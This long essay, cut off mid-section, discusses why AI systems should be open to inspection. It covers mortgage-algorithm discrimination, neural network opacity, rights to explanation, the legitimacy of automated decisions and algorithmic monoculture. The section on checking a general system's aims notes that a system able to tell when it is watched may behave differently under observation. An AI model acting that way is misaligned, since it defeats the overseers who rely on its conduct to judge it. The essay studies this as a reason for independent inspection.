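# Why AI systems should be open to inspection, and what that asks of powerful and scalable ones

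## What it means for an AI system to be open to inspection

An AI system is open to inspection when its makers have built it and made it available in a way that lets someone other than the system find out how and why it produces its outputs. Most writers call this transparency, but they use the word for several things, including a bank publishing its lending rules, a program simple enough to follow by hand, and a company answering a regulator's questions. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), a handbook chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that as AI takes on a larger role in society, its algorithms will need to be "not just powerful and scalable, but also transparent to inspection".

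The chapter opens with an invented lawsuit. A bank uses a machine-learning algorithm, a program that derives its rules from past examples, to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never receives an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps dropping. Of ten genuine applicants whom a separate panel of human judges rated equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

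Whether anyone can explain why an algorithm judges applicants by race depends on the kind of algorithm. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if it is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, it does this. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in mostly poor areas. Address history then acts as a proxy for race, even though race is not an input.

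### What an auditor can read in a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of questions that branches with each answer and ends in a decision. Suppose the bank's tree has only three:

1. Would the monthly payment exceed 35% of the applicant's income? If yes, reject. If no, go to question 2.
2. Has the applicant ever lived in one of the postcodes on a certain list? If no, approve. If yes, go to question 3.
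3. Do the applicant's savings cover twelve monthly payments? If yes, approve. If no, reject.

The list covers the city's poorest districts, where most residents are black. Six people apply. The tree receives everything in the table below except race.

| Applicant | Race | Payment above 35% of income | Ever lived in a listed postcode | Savings cover 12 payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
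| A | white | no | no | no | approve |
| B | black | no | yes | no | reject |
| C | white | no | yes | no | reject |
| D | black | no | no | no | approve |
| E | black | no | yes | yes | approve |
| F | white | yes | no | yes | reject |

A panel that looked at income and savings would call A, B, C and D equally qualified. Suppose a tester who cannot see the tree submits pairs of applications that differ in race but match on everything else she thinks relevant. If she pairs A with B, the white applicant gets the loan and the black applicant does not, which is evidence of unequal treatment. But if she pairs A with D, both get the loan, and if she pairs C with B, neither does. Resubmitting B's form under a white applicant's name would not change the decision, and the bank could cite that result in court. To find the cause, the tester has to suspect address history and vary it on its own. Matching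 her pairs on current address would not help, because the decision depends on where applicants have ever lived.

The auditor who has the decision tree can find question 2 in a minute. He can also tell B that larger savings would have reversed the decision but a larger salary would not have, because B's answers to questions 2 and 3 lead to rejection whatever the answer to question 1.

Reading the decision tree is not enough to decide the lawsuit. The auditor also needs a census to show that most people in the listed postcodes are black, and the training records to find out why the tree includes question 2. Borrowers from those districts may have defaulted more often, or the bank may have trained the tree on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers.

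Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, names two properties that make such a tree easy to read. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning. The bank's tree is both. If question 2 instead read "is variable 17 above 0.4?", the tree would still be simulatable but no longer decomposable, and the auditor would have very little to report.

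### Why a network's numbers do not explain themselves

A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units, each feeding its result to others. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, adds up the products along with a constant, and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. The stored multipliers are called weights, a term that in everyday use also covers the constants. An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular case. Activations change from case to case, while the weights stay the same.

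No one chooses a neural network's weights by hand. Training usually starts from random values, then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown," as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, so researchers typically do not know how their models do a given task. An engineer can say why a bridge has a certain beam, but the only recorded reason for a weight's value is that the error went down.

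A very small network makes the difficulty visible. Write *p*, *a* and *s* for the answers to the tree's three questions (payment, address, savings), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network has two units, *u* and *v*, and a final score:

- *u* = 0.4*p* + 1.3*a* − 1.7*s* − 0.2, or zero if that is negative
- *v* = 1.4*p* + 0.6*a* − 0.7*s* − 0.1, or zero if that is negative
- score = 0.7 − 1.1*u* − 1.5*v*; approve if the score is zero or more

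For applicant B, *p* = 0, *a* = 1 and *s* = 0. The activations are *u* = 1.1 and *v* = 0.5, the score is 0.7 − 1.21 − 0.75 = −1.26, and the bank rejects B. For applicant A, both activations are zero, the score is 0.7, and the bank approves the loan. The network and the tree agree on all eight combinations of answers, so no test application could tell them apart.

But no single number in the network represents the rule about addresses. The address answer enters both units, with a weight of 1.3 in one and 0.6 in the other. The savings answer has the opposite effect in both, and the payment answer also contributes. This hardly matters here, since anyone can tabulate the eight cases and recover the tree. With thirty yes/no questions, there would be more than a billion cases. Large language models have billions of weights and accept almost any text as input, and most of their units take in the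 unlabelled outputs of other units.

Even a weight on a clearly named input can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination can have a positive or negative weight in a simple model of flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who saw only that the weight was positive could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is to compute explanations of a model's decisions. It treats a model as a function that turns a list of yes/no answers into a yes/no decision. One problem it studies is determining whether changing at most *k* answers in a given list would change the decision. For decision trees, a computer can solve this in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete,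 which means that under the standard assumption P ≠ NP, no method solves it quickly in every case. This is true even when the computer has all the network's weights, so disclosing them does not remove the difficulty.

Barceló and colleagues note limits to this result. It concerns worst cases, and a typical network may be easier to analyse. The tree also does not do better on every problem they study. Finding the smallest set of answers that settles a decision by itself, as B's address and savings did, is NP-complete for the class of diagrams that generalises decision trees, but easy for a simple weighted sum. They claim only that computing time mostly agrees with common opinion about which models are readable, not that it is the right measure of what people can understand.

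Some researchers try to recover the missing explanation by studying a trained network's weights and activations. This is called mechanistic interpretability or, more plainly, internal inspection. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), they aim to identify the features, circuits and learned algorithms that give rise to a network's behaviour, in the belief that a description people can understand exists. The field does not yet share a formal definition of such a description. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that most of the field's methods rely on activations from running the network. Working from the weights alone is closer to reading a program than to watching it run. An inspector with white-box access should therefore be able to examine the weights and also run the network and record its activations.

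### Power and scale, each in two senses

"Powerful" and "scalable" each have two meanings, and arguments about inspection go wrong when they slide from one to the other.

A system can be powerful in capability, meaning how well it performs tasks, or in authority, meaning the control that it, or whoever runs it, has over what happens to people. A system can easily have a lot of one and little of the other. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had superhuman capability at chess but no authority over people. The bank's three-question tree is no more capable than a paper form, but it determines who can buy a house.

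Scale can likewise mean two things. Training scale is the computing, data and model size that go into building a system. Deployment scale is the number of people or decisions that one system handles. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are referring to computing when they complain that machine-learning journals focus mostly on how an algorithm scales up on larger parallel systems. But they also imagine an applicant whose excellent loan application no bank in the world will approve, for a reason that nobody can find out even in principle. That worry is about deployment, because an applicant rejected by a model that every bank licenses can't get a loan from any of them, whereas someone turned down by a loan officer with a grudge can try another branch.

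Roughly speaking, training scale makes a system harder to inspect, while authority and deployment scale make a hidden fault more harmful. The argument that people are owed reasons by whatever has authority over them applies fully to the small decision tree but not to Deep Blue. The argument that the most capable systems are unavoidably opaque may excuse the owner of a giant network, but it doesn't excuse a bank that refuses to show its decision tree.

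### Three sources of opacity

A rejected applicant who asks why may get no answer for three different reasons, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell describes in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Opacity, or not being open to inspection, can come from deliberate secrecy, when a company or government keeps its methods to itself. It can also come from a lack of expertise, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third source is the system's own complexity. The mathematics of learning from very many variables does not match the way people reason, so even specialists with full access can't understand the system.

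In the mortgage case, secrecy would be the obstacle if the bank declared its decision tree a trade secret, and a court order would solve that. Lack of expertise would be the obstacle if the applicant received the tree as four pages of computer code, and a competent friend or a public auditor would solve that. Complexity would be the obstacle if the bank gave an expert a large network, including its weights, and the expert still couldn't find the rule about addresses. Only a simpler model or better methods of internal inspection would help then.

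Accounts of present-day AI describe both secrecy and complexity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, finds that the behaviour and new abilities of general-purpose models are often "difficult to predict, even for developers". The report also warns that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Secrecy can also hide how complex a system is. If a bank keeps its method secret, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether it used three questions that its staff fully understand or a neural network that they cannot interpret.

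### What can be inspected, and by whom

So far "inspection" has mostly meant looking at the algorithm. A lawsuit like the applicant's would also examine the records the bank trained it on and what the bank's managers knew. The table lists the main things that can be inspected and what each audience can usually get, though practice varies a good deal between countries and companies.

| Object | Affected person | Public | Auditor | Regulator | Developer |
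|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | the decision in their own case | answers from systems anyone may use | test cases | test cases and past decisions | everything it logs |
| Reasoning text | whatever the product displays | whatever the product displays | full text, by agreement | full text, where the law allows | full text |
| Internals (weights, activations) | only if the developer publishes the weights | only if the developer publishes the weights | white-box access, by agreement | white-box access, where the law allows | full access |
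| Training records | rarely anything | summaries the company releases | records, by agreement | records, where the law allows | whatever it kept |
| Company conduct | replies to complaints | published policies, press reports, court files | internal documents, by agreement | documents and interviews, where the law allows | its own files |

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer. These steps are part of the model's output, even though they may look like a record of how it reached the answer. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanation, which can be useful without showing how the model works. He notes that people give the second kind of explanation all the time, although nobody can trace the workings of their brains step by step. An inspector needs separate evidence to tell whether a model's written steps match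 its actual computation.

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone with the necessary hardware and skill inspect its internals. *Beyond the binary*, a paper on such releases by the think tank CFG, describes weights as the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. Developers who compete on behaviour therefore tend to guard them.

By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had a Frontier AI Safety Framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks describe the tests and precautions that a developer intends to apply as its models become more capable. The public can read them to learn what a company has promised, but checking whether it kept the promise takes a different kind of access.

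### From Boden to Muehlhauser

The idea that people should be able to read and understand AI programs dates back to at least 1977. In *Social implications of intelligent machines*, published that year, the philosopher Margaret Boden examined precautions that programmers might take in writing and presenting their programs. She compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who knew enough magic to set the brooms working but couldn't stop them. To avoid this, she argued that "programs should be intelligible and explicit", so that what is going on isn't buried in the code.

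At that time programmers wrote most of the rules themselves, so they could choose to write clearly. They lost some of that choice when machines began to learn rules from examples. Alen Shapiro, in a 1980s thesis on chess endgames, reported that rules derived this way tended to be opaque to users. He got understandable rules by first having experts break the problem into parts. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, wanted designers to focus on making a machine's processes comprehensible rather than on using the machinery as efficiently as possible. They warned that systems that did not fit what they called the "human window" would become "so complex and opaque that they will be impossible to control". The consequences would be far more serious in a nuclear power station than in most offices.

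In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on the risks of advanced AI, described a tension between capability and transparency. Many of the most capable methods, including neural networks, were among the hardest to understand, while rule systems, decision trees and simple weighted sums were easy to understand but usually predicted less well. Researchers now try to measure the size of that gap. The post quotes the mortgage passage from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter, which was already circulating. It proposes putting disproportionate effort into both transparent methods and ways of making opaque ones more transparent. The two approaches now have rival supporters.

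Muehlhauser presented all this as a common view, and in a note announcing the post, also titled *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, he invited readers to say which parts were wrong. He himself suspected that some of a system's apparent clarity might come from the display through which people view it. An unclear display was part of the reason an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655. He also questioned whether comparisons of transparency hold as systems grow. A program of 200 logical rules may well be clearer than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, which is a diagram of linked variables with probabilities attached, but he wasn't sure this is still true with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. According to the MIRI post, people can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability it assigns to a given claim, which they may not be able to do with the rules.

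Later work mostly supports this doubt. Lipton argues that no family of models is inherently readable, and that a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Transparency also depends on how a model's parts combine, as well as how many there are. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies models that combine the outputs of several smaller ones. A computer can efficiently explain the decisions of a few combined decision trees. For linear models, the task is intractable even with a small fixed number of them, again assuming P ≠ NP, although each is about as simple as a model can be.

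An auditor can still follow a single decision in a large tree. If the tree is evenly balanced and has 100,000 possible endings, each applicant passes through only about seventeen questions. He could read B's seventeen aloud in court, but he could not hold the other branches in his head, or promise the judge from reading alone that none of them contains a second list of postcodes.

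## The case that power over people must be open to inspection

Knowing how a decision tree or a neural network works does not settle whether a bank owes a rejected applicant an explanation. That is a moral and political question. The case that the bank does owe her one, and that everyone else with authority over people is in the same position, rests on four premises:

1. Some jobs carry authority over people. These jobs come with requirements, which still apply when a machine takes over the work.
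2. One requirement is that the people affected can find out why a decision went as it did. Otherwise they can neither adapt to it nor contest it.
3. Where the decisions amount to governing, the public must also be able to check that whoever makes them follows proper rules and has the right to make them.
4. Both duties grow heavier as one system decides about more people.

If all four hold, a system with authority over people must be open to inspection, even if it is as simple as a paper form. A separate safety argument is based on how capable a system is, and would apply to a system with no authority over anyone.

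### Requirements that stay with the job

The first premise, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that an algorithm "inherits the social requirements" when it takes over thinking that people used to do and that has a social side. They list responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and predictability among these requirements. Other challenges of machine ethics, they write, are much like any other design problem. For example, keeping a robot arm from crushing people is no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa.

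They explain several of these requirements through the jobs that need them. Courts follow precedent because people can only write contracts if they know how a court will read them, though binding future decisions to past ones may look perverse to an engineer. A scanner that looks for bombs in luggage has to withstand people who search for a shape that hides a pistol placed beside it. Responsibility is at risk even when an official can overrule the machine. If she overrules it and is wrong, she takes the blame, so she has a strong reason to let the machine decide.

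A requirement on people carries over to an AI system only if the reason for it still applies. Lorry drivers must rest after a certain number of hours because they get tired, so a self-driving lorry doesn't need the same rule. But the reasons for most of the requirements on the list clearly still apply. Borrowers need to plan around a bank's rules whether a clerk or a neural network applies them, and smugglers will probe a scanner at least as hard as they would probe a guard.

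Transparency is the disputed requirement, because it isn't obvious that human decisions were ever transparent. In a 2019 article on whether we apply a double standard to algorithms and people, John Zerilli and co-authors argue that human decision-makers are much more opaque than we like to think. If people often make up their reasons afterwards, then a demand to see the inner workings of a decision tool sets a standard that no loan officer could meet. Zerilli and his co-authors would rather explain algorithms the way we already explain human action, in terms of aims and beliefs. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a related distinction between the causes that lead to a decision and the reasons a rational agent would give for it, which are what count for responsibility.

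Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, finds this view of human reasoning too depressing, but offers a reply that works even if the view is correct. When a planning office refuses a permit, people need to know which rule the officer applied, what evidence she had, whether she treated similar cases alike and whether the decision was hers to make. They don't need to know what went on in her head. The office can answer those questions even if the officer has no insight into herself, and a bank that uses a neural network could answer most of them too.

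Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further and defend a double standard. They hold that in some kinds of situation, including automated transport, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Traffic accidents suggest one reason. When a driver hits a cyclist and says he didn't see her, we can learn little more from him, and little about other drivers. When a self-driving car hits a cyclist, every car with the same software may have the same fault. Engineers can fix it if they can find it, but an account of what the car "believed" would not show them what to repair.

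*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that had too many applicants in the 1980s and built a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, just as the human selectors had done. So the selectors had not been very open about how they chose. But anyone with the program can rerun it on the same application with the sex changed, which is impossible with a past admissions committee.

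The double-standard objection therefore defeats the demand for a full account of every decision's causes, but not the demand for rules, evidence and a responsible official.

### What a refused person can do with an explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating schoolteachers, and used its ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares them to the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him, and argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

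On the account of rights Vredenburgh uses, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must do so better than the alternatives would, and without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably reject. The interest here, which she calls informed self-advocacy, is in being able to have a say in the rules, arrange one's life to meet them, and challenge mistakes and unfairness. A mortgage applicant who doesn't know that the bank considers her old addresses cannot object to that rule, and she won't think to check whether the bank has the right addresses on file. Vredenburgh applies the right only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, so it doesn't cover a chess club.

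Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence of unfairness. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. Every application involved a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and if they knew only that they had scored "red", they would have no idea why an employer thought the score mattered, or whether it should.

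In her view, decision-makers owe people the rule, the main reasons for it, and general information about what produces the result the rule looks for, such as what helps borrowers repay, but not the full computation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to thousands of people on benefits, shows how useful this limited disclosure can be. The system took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over the fortnights. Imagine a fruit picker who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and who claims benefits only while she is out of work. Her average is A$1,000, so the system treats her as having earned that much in every fortnight in which she claimed, and sends her a debt notice. Once she knows about the averaging, she can contest the notice with her payslips, without seeing the code.

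Unlike Robodebt's rule, a large network's cannot be stated in a sentence. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on approximation, in which computer scientists build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether its outputs match the complex model's on new cases. But the simpler model can match closely and still leave out what matters. If the postcode question in the mortgage case changes the result for three applicants in a hundred, a simple model that ignores addresses will agree with the bank's model 97% of the time. The bank could then give the applicant an explanation that is nearly always accurate but omits the subject of her lawsuit. Vredenburgh acknowledges the worry that simplified models may give people an illusion of understanding. So a right to a true explanation is worth little unless someone independent can check the explanation against the actual model.

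In some cases she would forbid opaque procedures altogether. When a high-stakes system imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, people must have the chance to learn how to comply. For benefits such as jobs, she accepts more abstract explanations, as long as applicants are equally able to understand the criteria. American law already treats the two differently. Lenders must give the principal reasons for every adverse credit decision, whereas employers have to justify a hiring practice only after a suspicious statistical pattern appears. European law also offers something close to the right she defends. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The newer AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part that certain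 high-risk systems played in a decision.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg deny that there is a general right to an explanation. According to a summary by MINT, a philosophy lab with which both are affiliated, their *No right to an explanation* (2025) argues that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes matter. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the usual motives for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

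These objections are strong against a right to an account of every automated decision, since nobody needs one for a film recommendation. They are weaker against a right that covers only high-stakes decisions by institutions people cannot avoid. Outcomes are also hard to judge in exactly these cases. If the bank wrongly refuses a sound borrower, she never gets a loan to repay, so the bank has no record of its mistake. Lazar makes the same point about bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in custody because software predicts that the police will arrest him again, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

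### What those who govern owe the governed

Vredenburgh's right to an explanation belongs to individuals, but Lazar thinks the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, including people the decision did not affect.

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. He defines governing as choosing, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution runs. Welfare agencies do this, and so do social media companies when they police speech. He argues that such power is in tension with individual freedom, equality and collective self-rule, even if all the decisions made with it are good. Its holders have to use it for the right ends, in the right way, and with a right to do so, and good results bear only on the first of these requirements.

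That leads him to what he calls the publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. His example is a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret computer lottery and keeps no record. The next day one of them tells you to pick up some rubbish. She is a constable, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over you, because authority consists partly in people being able to recognise it.

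The constables are a persuasive example of why people must be able to tell who holds power. It is less clear that people must also know the reasons for each decision. Juries in English and American criminal trials deliberate in private and give no reasons, and few people think this makes their verdicts illegitimate. But the charge, the evidence, the judge's instructions and the method of choosing jurors are all public.

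Lazar's position can accommodate juries because he cares more about explaining decision systems than single decisions. He wants to know which rule a system applied, what data its makers trained it on, who authorised its use, and whether a trivial change to the input would have reversed the result. He explicitly says that technical explanations of a model's internals are not essential. That is easy to accept for the rule and the authorisation, which are matters of record. But he also wants evidence that the system responds to features that are relevant to the decision, and it is doubtful that documents could provide this for a large network. Someone would have to run the model, and perhaps examine its internals.

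*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) examines theories of state legitimacy based on consent, public reason and democratic authorisation, and finds the prevailing understanding of legitimacy ill-suited to establishing whether an automated decision system is legitimate. Lazar relies on democratic authorisation, so if the paper is right, citizens could have a complete explanation and still not know what standard to hold it to. They would still need the explanation, but it would settle less than Lazar hopes.

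It is also uncertain how much of this applies to a bank. Lazar argues that private companies govern too, and that agreeing to their terms and conditions isn't meaningful consent when there is no reasonable alternative. But one lender among many does not set norms for borrowers the way a welfare agency does for claimants. Unless all the lenders use the same model, the applicant's complaint is stronger if it is based on her own need to understand and contest the decision.

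### Ten lenders and one model

A creditworthy applicant applies to ten lenders, each of which wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, they all make the same decision, so the chance is one in ten.

The number of mistakes is the same either way. If 1,000 sound applicants each try all ten lenders, they receive about 1,000 wrongful refusals in total. When the lenders decide independently, these refusals are spread over roughly 650 people, nearly all of whom get three or fewer and so have at least seven offers. With a shared model, they all fall on 100 people, who are refused by every lender and can't buy a house. If nine lenders share the model and only the tenth decides independently, the chance of being refused by all ten drops from one in ten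 to one in a hundred.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this outcome homogenisation and proposes measuring it by dividing the rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each decision-maker rejects people. For the ten lenders with a shared model, the ratio is a billion. The measure is meant to separate concentration from accuracy, so it does not measure harm. If the shared model improves and wrongly refuses only 5% of sound applicants, half as many people lose out, but the ratio rises 512-fold.

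In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider why concentration should matter morally if each refusal on its own might be blameless. They argue that a lender does not wrong someone merely by turning her down for a silly reason, as long as the reason isn't something like race and the lender hasn't promised otherwise. The lender has no duty to borrowers to pursue its own profits efficiently. But shutting a person out of a large part of an important area of life requires a justification, and "this model makes us money" may not be enough of one, even when it is true.

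That supports the premise that scale makes the duty heavier. Whether the duty is one of inspection is less clear, because Creel and Hellman propose variety as the remedy. Suppose two hiring models each find nine of the ten qualified applicants, but one misses Alice and the other misses Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If ten employers each toss a coin to choose between the models, the chance that all of them miss her is one in 1,024, and nobody has to work out why the first model rejects her.

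Vredenburgh notes that a personalised explanation of any one credit-scoring model matters less when banks use several. It must therefore matter more when they all use the same one. Somebody also has to be able to discover that they do, because an applicant refused by ten lenders cannot tell whether they judged her separately or all relied on one supplier's model.

Scale strengthens Lazar's argument as well. COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and American courts have used it in decisions about pre-trial detention. Lazar writes that in the past, no individual could sway bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through legislation or the courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling the engineers to favour one definition of fairness over another.

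Actual markets lie somewhere between ten independent lenders and one shared model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems, so many end up using the same ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides the first large-scale evidence of the effects in deployed hiring software. It examines screening models from the supplier pymetrics, 42 of which screen applicants for more than one company. An applicant would have to send 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Some people are rejected everywhere even when different pymetrics models assess them. By contrast, in the largest earlier study of hiring, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 big American firms, the rate of total rejection matched what independent employers would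 produce.

Needing 25 applications instead of 10 is a real burden, but the difference is far smaller than that between one in ten and one in ten billion. Some of the people whom every employer rejected may also have been wrong for the work, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake. The burden may also fall unevenly. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in large language models lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring.

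The decision-makers can lose out too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several firms use the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for any one firm in isolation. Roughly, a second firm with its own method can find good candidates the first one missed, and a shared algorithm removes that second opinion.

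*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) nevertheless doubts that a shared algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion. The ten-lender calculation assumes that the shared model has the same error rate as the lenders it replaces and that those lenders err independently, and either assumption may not hold. If every loan officer in a city refuses black applicants, ten banks are no better for them than one, and a single fairer model would be an improvement. So the premise about scale holds only in a weaker form. A shared system makes a hidden fault worse for the people it affects, but whether it excludes more people depends on what it replaced.

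### Checking what a general system is trying to do

The safety argument in the second section of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter begins with a toaster. Its designer has bread in mind, and if someone puts cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire. Engineers who design a nuclear reactor likewise think through the specific things that could go wrong and prepare for each. This approach already failed to fit Deep Blue. If its programmers had supplied what they considered a good move for every position, it would have played no better than they did. They gave up predicting its moves and could be confident only that the moves would tend to lead to a win.

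A general AI system will face situations nobody has imagined, so no list of safe actions can cover them all. Its makers have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, as something like "actions that do not harm people". That works only if the system itself calculates the consequences of its actions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that the makers must verify what the system is trying to do, since they cannot verify its behaviour in every context. Inspecting its design might confirm that it is searching for solutions people would call ethical, even if nobody could predict which solution it would find.

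The claim about unforeseeable behaviour has held up well. Lazar notes that models trained only to predict missing or upcoming text turned out to be capable of translating, playing chess and operating other software, and that nobody can predict which abilities greater scale will bring.

The claim that verifying a system's aims requires looking inside it needs more support. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written it in. Nobody writes an aim into a trained network, and networks with quite different aims might score equally well on the same training examples. That makes it more important to check the aims, but it also means that an inspector may not find an aim written down anywhere in the weights. The alternative is to infer aims from conduct, as people do with one another. This works badly with anyone who can tell when they are being watched, a problem auditors already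 face with bank clerks.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky say only that inspection "might" verify a system's aims, and they require that any such check never declare a system safe unless it is. The argument shows that if a system is so general that no set of tests can represent its uses, someone needs evidence about its aims, and its internals are one place to look. This goes well beyond what Vredenburgh or Lazar asks for.

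### Inspection by everyone or by someone

Vredenburgh would give people free experts, like caseworkers and legal aid, because she thinks it neither realistic nor desirable for people to deal on their own with all the institutions that affect them. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that a single applicant could not. Vredenburgh cites Indiana's trial of automated welfare decisions. Before the trial, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could call a caseworker and ask which document was missing. According to a state senator, they had nobody to call during the trial.

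Lazar proposes that elected representatives inspect a system on the public's behalf when opening it to everyone would defeat its purpose. An army need not explain its AI-assisted decisions to the enemy, but it must explain them, in a secure setting, to the representatives of the people it defends. The same arrangement would suit the luggage scanner, because smugglers would benefit from knowing how it works. Inspection for safety would require even fewer people. A small group of specialists with white-box access could do it, provided that they did not depend on the developer for their jobs.

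*Beyond transparency*, on governments' use of machine learning, objects to leaving so much to intermediaries. It argues that two common remedies, transparency and counterfactual explanations (statements such as "with more savings, you would have got the loan"), both create problematic dependence among the public, officials and AI experts. It proposes explanations designed to help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility. The objection also applies to Lazar's representatives and Vredenburgh's experts. If a representative inspects a system in a secure room and reports that all is well, voters cannot check her report.

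The public needs to know directly that a system is in use, who authorised it, what rules it should follow, and which other lenders or agencies rely on it. Publishing this information would seldom help a smuggler or a fraudster, and it does not require opening the model to the public. A person whom the system has refused also needs to know why. Only the people who check that the stated reasons are the real ones need access to the model.

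## The case for using only models that people can read

If a bank's model were simple enough to serve as its own explanation, nobody would need to check the stated reasons against the real ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models. She objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. She writes that what counts as readable varies by field, but that a readable model for data in tables is usually short, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

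### Why an explanation added later can mislead

If such an explanation matched the opaque model's computation perfectly, the bank could discard the model and use the explanation to make decisions. So if the bank does need the opaque model, the explanation must be wrong about it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation misstates the model's decision for the other 10%, and Rudin sees no reason to trust it even for the 90%.

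Two models may produce the same outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the reoffending scores from COMPAS, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these records, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS does not use it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) supports explanations of this kind, but it also cites a study in which some methods produced reassuring explanations of untrained models.

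Rudin's argument works best against explanations that are supposed to cover a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true. Applicant B's address and savings are enough to determine her rejection, and a bank could in principle establish a fact like that about a neural network. Rudin replies that narrow explanations often leave out too much. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, but they don't show how the network used those parts. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

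### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a case decides it.

A scoring system adds up small whole-number points. Rudin reproduces one with five lines that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. For example, it adds one point for being 18 to 24 at release and one for having two or more prior arrests, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 26.9%.

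A generalised additive model is more flexible:

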